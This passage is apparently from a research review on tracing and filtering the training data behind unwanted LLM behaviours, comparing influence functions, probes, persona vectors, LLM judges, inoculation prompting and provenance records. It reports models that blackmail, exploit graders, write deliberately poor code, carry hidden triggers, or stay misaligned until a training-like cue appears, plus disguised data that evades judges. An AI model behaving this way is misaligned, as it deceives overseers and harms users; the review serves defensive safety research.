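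This account resembles the last explanation on Engels and Nanda's list, that the trait existed before SFT. The two studies may therefore have found filtering ineffective for different reasons. Gemini's date confusion and blackmail depended on who wrote the SFT answers, whereas most of OLMo's habits seem to have already been present, so that any assistant training would bring them out. Replacing a small set of answers worked for Gemini but might not affect those OLMo habits.

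The distinction between taught and elicited behaviours does not predict every result. Rosser and Lee class validating feelings as taught, yet could not filter it out. They repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo from before mid-training, which had seen less assistant-like text. Filtering then worked somewhat better, most clearly for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the documents. This fits their explanation, but the models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the improvement may just reflect worse training.

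The small scale of the runs also limits the conclusion. Rosser and Lee's model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before SFT and 98% for the published OLMo 3. A short run with a LoRA add-on may bring out existing habits but teach few new ones, which would make SFT look less responsible than it is. In the full dataset, a phrase found in 0.2% of documents would appear in about 5,000 documents. Those documents could teach the habit directly, and filtering them out might then have a visible effect. With only 100 questions per behaviour, the tests could also have missed small improvements.

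### Why refusal was different

Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal. Refusal also did not increase when Rosser and Lee trained the model on programming or science alone. When they combined the programming data with the quarter of the full sample most closely linked to refusal, the behaviour returned, at a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is good evidence that the documents cause refusal, since removing them weakened it and adding them restored it.

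The timing fits as well, since Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in an assistant version of OLMo 3 became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Refusal probably depends on particular documents because the rest of the data has nothing similar to replace them. Training on programming problems, for example, teaches an assistant to comply. Developers usually want to keep refusal, but a filter that discards every conversation containing a harmful request would discard the refusals too.

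Filtering can also stop a model from unlearning refusal. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2, an earlier model that refused certain harmful requests after SFT but answered them after DPO if they came with an instruction about form, such as a 50-word limit. This fault was unintentional. In many of the preference pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the one marked as worse refused.

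The researchers ranked the 378,000 pairs by their apparent contribution and tried three remedies, retraining the model each time.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "better" and "worse" in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Delete all data from four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Swapping the labels beat deletion here too, though Epifano points out that it did so only at the largest of the three sizes tested. Deletion probably worked much better than in the SFT studies because the same dataset contained other pairs that rewarded refusal. Once the worst pairs were gone, the remaining pairs taught the behaviour that the developers wanted. The most effective remedy removed everything that four models had written, so it did not depend on judging individual pairs.

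## Do filters that read for meaning or look inside the model do better?

Rosser and Lee could not find the examples behind most of OLMo's habits. To check that their methods could work, they also ran them on a dataset where they already knew which examples were bad.

### A test with known bad examples

Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 answers containing risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time on eight general questions. The chat examples alone caused no misalignment, so a perfect filter could have removed the effect. Each filtering method scored all 12,000 examples, and the researchers deleted the 6,000 with the highest scores and trained again on the rest.

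| How the researchers chose the 6,000 deletions | Bad examples caught | Bad share of the remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletions | – | 50% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 50% | 13.94% |
| Influence estimates | 70.8% | 29% | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 32% | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 24% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 3% | 0.00% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples, but they were too few to have a visible effect. Recall doesn't explain every result, though. The influence estimates caught slightly more bad examples than the activation method, yet the model trained on the data they filtered was twice as misaligned. Either the two methods left behind different kinds of bad example, or chance in training made the difference.

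This was an easy case for a filter because all the bad examples came from one source and were bad in the same way. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes financial data of this kind, in which the assistant recommends putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. A word list would have trouble catching this advice because the vocabulary is ordinary, but anyone who knows a little about money can see that it is bad. A cruder filter that deleted everything about personal finance would probably have worked nearly as well. The researchers also knew how much to delete, because exactly half the data was bad.

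The judge had the same instructions as in the OLMo study, apart from the description of the behaviour, so it probably did not fail because it could not read well enough. More likely, no small group of examples caused most of those habits.

### What a judge needs to know

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the answer that might encourage the behaviour indirectly, such as accepting a flawed premise or avoiding disagreement. To refine the instructions, Rosser and Lee compared the judge's scores on 100 documents with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

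A developer can use a judge without access to the model's internals, because the judge needs only a description of the behaviour. But someone has to think of the behaviour first, and it has to be visible in the examples. It was barely visible in the plans from the deletion experiment.

When the bad examples are openly bad, a much smaller classifier may be enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard, a classifier for harmful questions and answers, on an equal mix of good and bad advice. Given one good example and one bad one, WildGuard would rank the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time.

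Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, gave classifiers a harder task. Half of their 1,000 examples were harmless, a quarter were business advice that flattered the user, and a quarter were programming answers in which the assistant deliberately did poor work. The researchers kept only bad examples that a safety monitor had failed to flag. A classifier built on a frontier model missed some of them, especially the poor programming work, but it caught more after the researchers told it which bad behaviours the dataset was likely to teach. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that deliberately disguised data can get past even a judge that has been told what to look for.

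### Probes and persona vectors

A linear probe scores a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To build one, Rosser and Lee had a larger OLMo model write some answers that strongly displayed a behaviour and some that did the opposite. They recorded the activations for both kinds and trained a simple classifier to find the direction that best separates them. The score of a training example *x* is

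*s*(*x*) = *w* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*),

where *h*(*x*) is the example's average activations, *μ* is the average over the whole training set, and *w* is the separating direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose there are only two activations and *w* is (0.6, 0.8). An example that differs from the average by (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, while one that differs by (−1, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The filter would delete the first before the second.

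Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a similar tool, the persona vector, in 2025. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from nothing more than a written description of a trait. The persona vector *v* is the average activations for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't. To screen training data, a developer calculates the projection difference,

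*P* = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *a* stands for the activations, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data, and *y*′ is the answer that the model would have written itself.

It matters how a training answer compares with the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose *v* represents flattery. One training answer scores 5, but the model's own answer also scores 5, so training on it would teach the model little. Another training answer scores only 2, but the model's own answer scores −1. The projection difference is 3, and training on this answer would make the model more flattering. A filter that looked only at the training answers would delete the first one instead of the second.

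According to the book, this kind of screening catches problems that ordinary LLM-based content filters miss. In principle, a vector for condescension could give the memo about the sales team a high score even though its words are polite. This hasn't been shown, because the experiments described here used bad advice, insecure code and similar data, not polite insults. A vector can also pick up any topic or style that happened to be more common in the answers used to build it.

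The activation method in Rosser and Lee's table measures how training changed the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then looks for training examples on which the activations changed in the same direction. It therefore requires a model that has already been through the training.

### Influence functions and the problem of shared words

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The formula is

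*I*(*z*) = −∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error on training example *z*, and *φ* is a measure of the behaviour. The gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. The Hessian *H* describes how the training error curves around the current weights. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) estimates how the weights would move if *z* counted more in training, and multiplying by ∇*φ* converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

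Suppose a model has a single weight, and ∇*L* is −2, *H* is 4 and ∇*φ* is 3. Each unit of extra emphasis on the example moves the weight by 2/4 = 0.5, which raises the behaviour by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A real model has billions of weights, so *H* is far too large to calculate exactly, and researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC.

Developers often measure *φ* on one particular answer, which biases the ranking towards training examples that share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple keyword search matched or beat influence methods at tracing facts to their sources. In the paper's own example, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms,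 tax relief and dining. A filter based on this ranking would share a weakness of word lists and require much more computation.

Kowal and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere, developed Concept Influence. It uses the same formula but defines *φ* as *v* · *a*(*x*), the strength of a trait's vector in the model's activations, instead of the model's error on one answer. For the revenge question, this method identified training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the misaligned part of the data.

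The researchers also show how Concept Influence relates to persona vectors. If one leaves out *H* and the terms that connect weights to activations, the formula reduces approximately to the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answer as well gives *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*), which they call a vector filter. They timed the methods on 1,000 examples:

| Method | What the developer needs first | Time for 1,000 examples |
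|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | A vector for the trait | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The vector, and the model's own answer to every prompt | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | A trained model, and answers that show the behaviour | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | A trained model, test prompts and the vector | 1,170 seconds |

The last two figures leave out the computation needed to estimate *H*⁻¹, which is itself large. Rosser and Lee's influence calculation took about two hours on eight high-end processors, but the most demanding part did not have to be repeated for each behaviour. Their judge used more compute in total because it had to reread all the documents for every behaviour. Retraining the model to check the results used more than either.

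To compare accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect maths, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, deleting the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced "evil" answers more than deleting those that standard influence functions ranked highest. The methods that need less compute also worked well on opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable on maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. A wrong calculation may not resemble evil in the model's activations, even if training on many wrong calculations makes the model give more evil answers.

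The ranking changed on real assistant data. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2–3% is toxic. Training on the full collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of this improvement may come from training on far less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount used.

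### Some bad examples matter more than others

A filter that reads for meaning ranks examples by how bad they look, which differs from how much damage they do. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from the bad-advice datasets that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) introduced. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced it to about 40%, while deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

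WildGuard's ranking of the same examples was much less useful. Removing the fifth it scored as most harmful had no clear effect, although it could separate good advice from bad almost perfectly. In a mixture of good and bad advice, influence scores were worse than WildGuard at identifying the bad examples, ranking a good–bad pair correctly 92% of the time, but filtering with them worked at least as well.

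To find out what made an example influential, the researchers then had a judge rate the advice for properties such as subtlety, potential harm and how vulnerable the user seemed. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed the model less than selecting by influence. So the ratings did not capture part of what makes an example damaging.

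Influence scores depend partly on the model used to compute them. Scores from two training runs of the same model agreed closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. OLMo's own scores worked best for filtering OLMo's data, so a developer could not rely on a ranking made for another model. A model trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned.

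### Judging the dataset as a whole

Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset before training. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one of 16 bad behaviours.

Frontier models were poor at this when asked directly. Given one case in which the behaviour had increased and one in which it had not, they ranked the two correctly between 48% and 65% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% in the study by Ye and colleagues, but the models there were told that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list of eight.

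A more structured system reached 80%. GPT-5 first searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are. A model then scores how consistently the data pushes towards each bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these scores with how often each behaviour appears after fine-tuning in general and how prone the target model already is to it. The formula relies mostly on the highest score across all the behaviours, which fits the evidence that a dataset can teach a broad character as well as a specific habit.

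The researchers used these forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real training collection. On multiple-choice tests, the method added the least misalignment for all four models, with a tie on one. But results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer, open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with the forecasts and 0.13 with no filtering, a difference within the margin of error. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the forecasts to warn about a dataset than for using them to choose which examples to delete.

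### Correcting answers or changing the teacher

The same tools can select examples to correct instead of delete. Epifano had a judge pick the quarter of the bad medical answers that looked most harmful, then had another model correct them. This reduced misalignment by 3.5 percentage points more than correcting a random quarter did. So a judge can be useful even if deleting the answers it picks would achieve little.

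Corrected answers also helped repair a model that was already misaligned. Epifano gave one copy of the model a short round of training on corrected medical answers and another the same amount of training on ordinary chat. The first copy's misalignment rate was then 12.5 points lower than the second's. Good answers to different medical questions worked about as well, so a developer would not need to know exactly which questions had received bad answers.

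Changing the teacher model, as Engels and Nanda did for Gemini, goes further because nobody has to identify the bad examples. But it is expensive for a large dataset and can't help when the trait comes from the prompts or pretraining. The nearest equivalent for pretraining data is rewriting harmful pages, as Maini and colleagues did.

### Stating the bad trait openly

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples and adds a sentence that openly states the trait they would otherwise imply. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with harmless traits, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When the trained model was given new questions without that instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

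The researchers think this happens because training changes a model most on examples it predicts poorly. The instruction makes Spanish predictable, so training does less to make the model use Spanish in general. Nothing in the prompt accounts for the capitals, so the model learns to use them generally.

They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploit flaws in their grading, and the third contained unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The added sentence greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The third case illustrates the method's advantage over filtering, because a judge would have found nothing harmful to delete.

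The prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. The developer doesn't need to find the bad examples, however. In one test, half the data paired insecure code with a secret trigger. A prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly reduced the effect, although it didn't identify the trigger or the affected examples. The researchers also found early signs that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

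The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so the method can't replace a filter if the flawed code itself is the problem. Anthropic's production training results are more directly relevant to developers. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation during that training reduced the misalignment that came from exploiting graders by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

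### When the misbehaviour returns

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation and two other common remedies can leave misbehaviour that reappears when a prompt resembles the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in smaller models fine-tuned on bad advice.

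| Training data or remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code diluted to 20% of the data (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 good chat examples after the insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation against bad advice (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.2% | 48.1% |

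The cue in the first two rows was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. This matters for filtering because the bad examples a filter misses are also diluted among good ones. Even if a recall of 67% prevents misalignment on ordinary questions about other subjects, the model might still misbehave when a prompt resembles the examples the filter missed.

A second experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model then behaved normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

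The third row covers the security-class control, which had seemed safe. GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when a prompt said the answer was for a class. This supports the referee's suspicion that the model had learned to respond to a cue. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

The 48.1% in the last row is less surprising than it looks because the cue was the inoculation prompt itself, an explicit request for malice. Other triggers are more worrying. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while an untrained copy did not.

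In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a question used the same answer format as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this. But repeating that sentence later brought the rate close to 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced far fewer unexpected triggers.

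Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would be triggers by comparing each prompt's effect on the model's activations with the average activations for the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the prompt brought back misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers could use activations to choose prompts for safety tests.

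Two features of training weakened the effect in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the inoculation prompt brought back misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for answers from another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's production training has both features, which may partly explain its better results.

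Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a small add-on to the model's weights. They trained the add-on to have the bad trait, kept it attached and unchanged while the model learned the main task, and removed it before the model went into use. This works even for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. The basic version also produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. However, it tended to suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones, and the margins of error across the nine tests were wide.

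### Keeping records and testing models

Provenance records list the source of each example and, if a model wrote it, which model. They let a developer act on a whole source when the problem isn't visible in individual examples. Goodfire's most effective remedy for OLMo 2 depended on these records. But the records don't show whether a source has a bad trait. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining them with audits of whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

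A developer can test the teacher before using its outputs, but only for traits that someone has thought of. Tests of the student have the same limitation, and conditional misalignment adds another, because a model can pass every ordinary test question but fail when one mentions fishing. Developers who keep their training data can write tests that copy its formats and subjects, but an outside auditor without the data would have to guess which formats and subjects to test.

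Comparing a model's activations before and after training may reduce the guesswork. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools could reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning dataset from this comparison alone. For example, an auditor who found a trace of fish recipes would know to ask about fishing trips. An assistant's training data covers thousands of subjects, so a trace of one small part would probably be harder to find.
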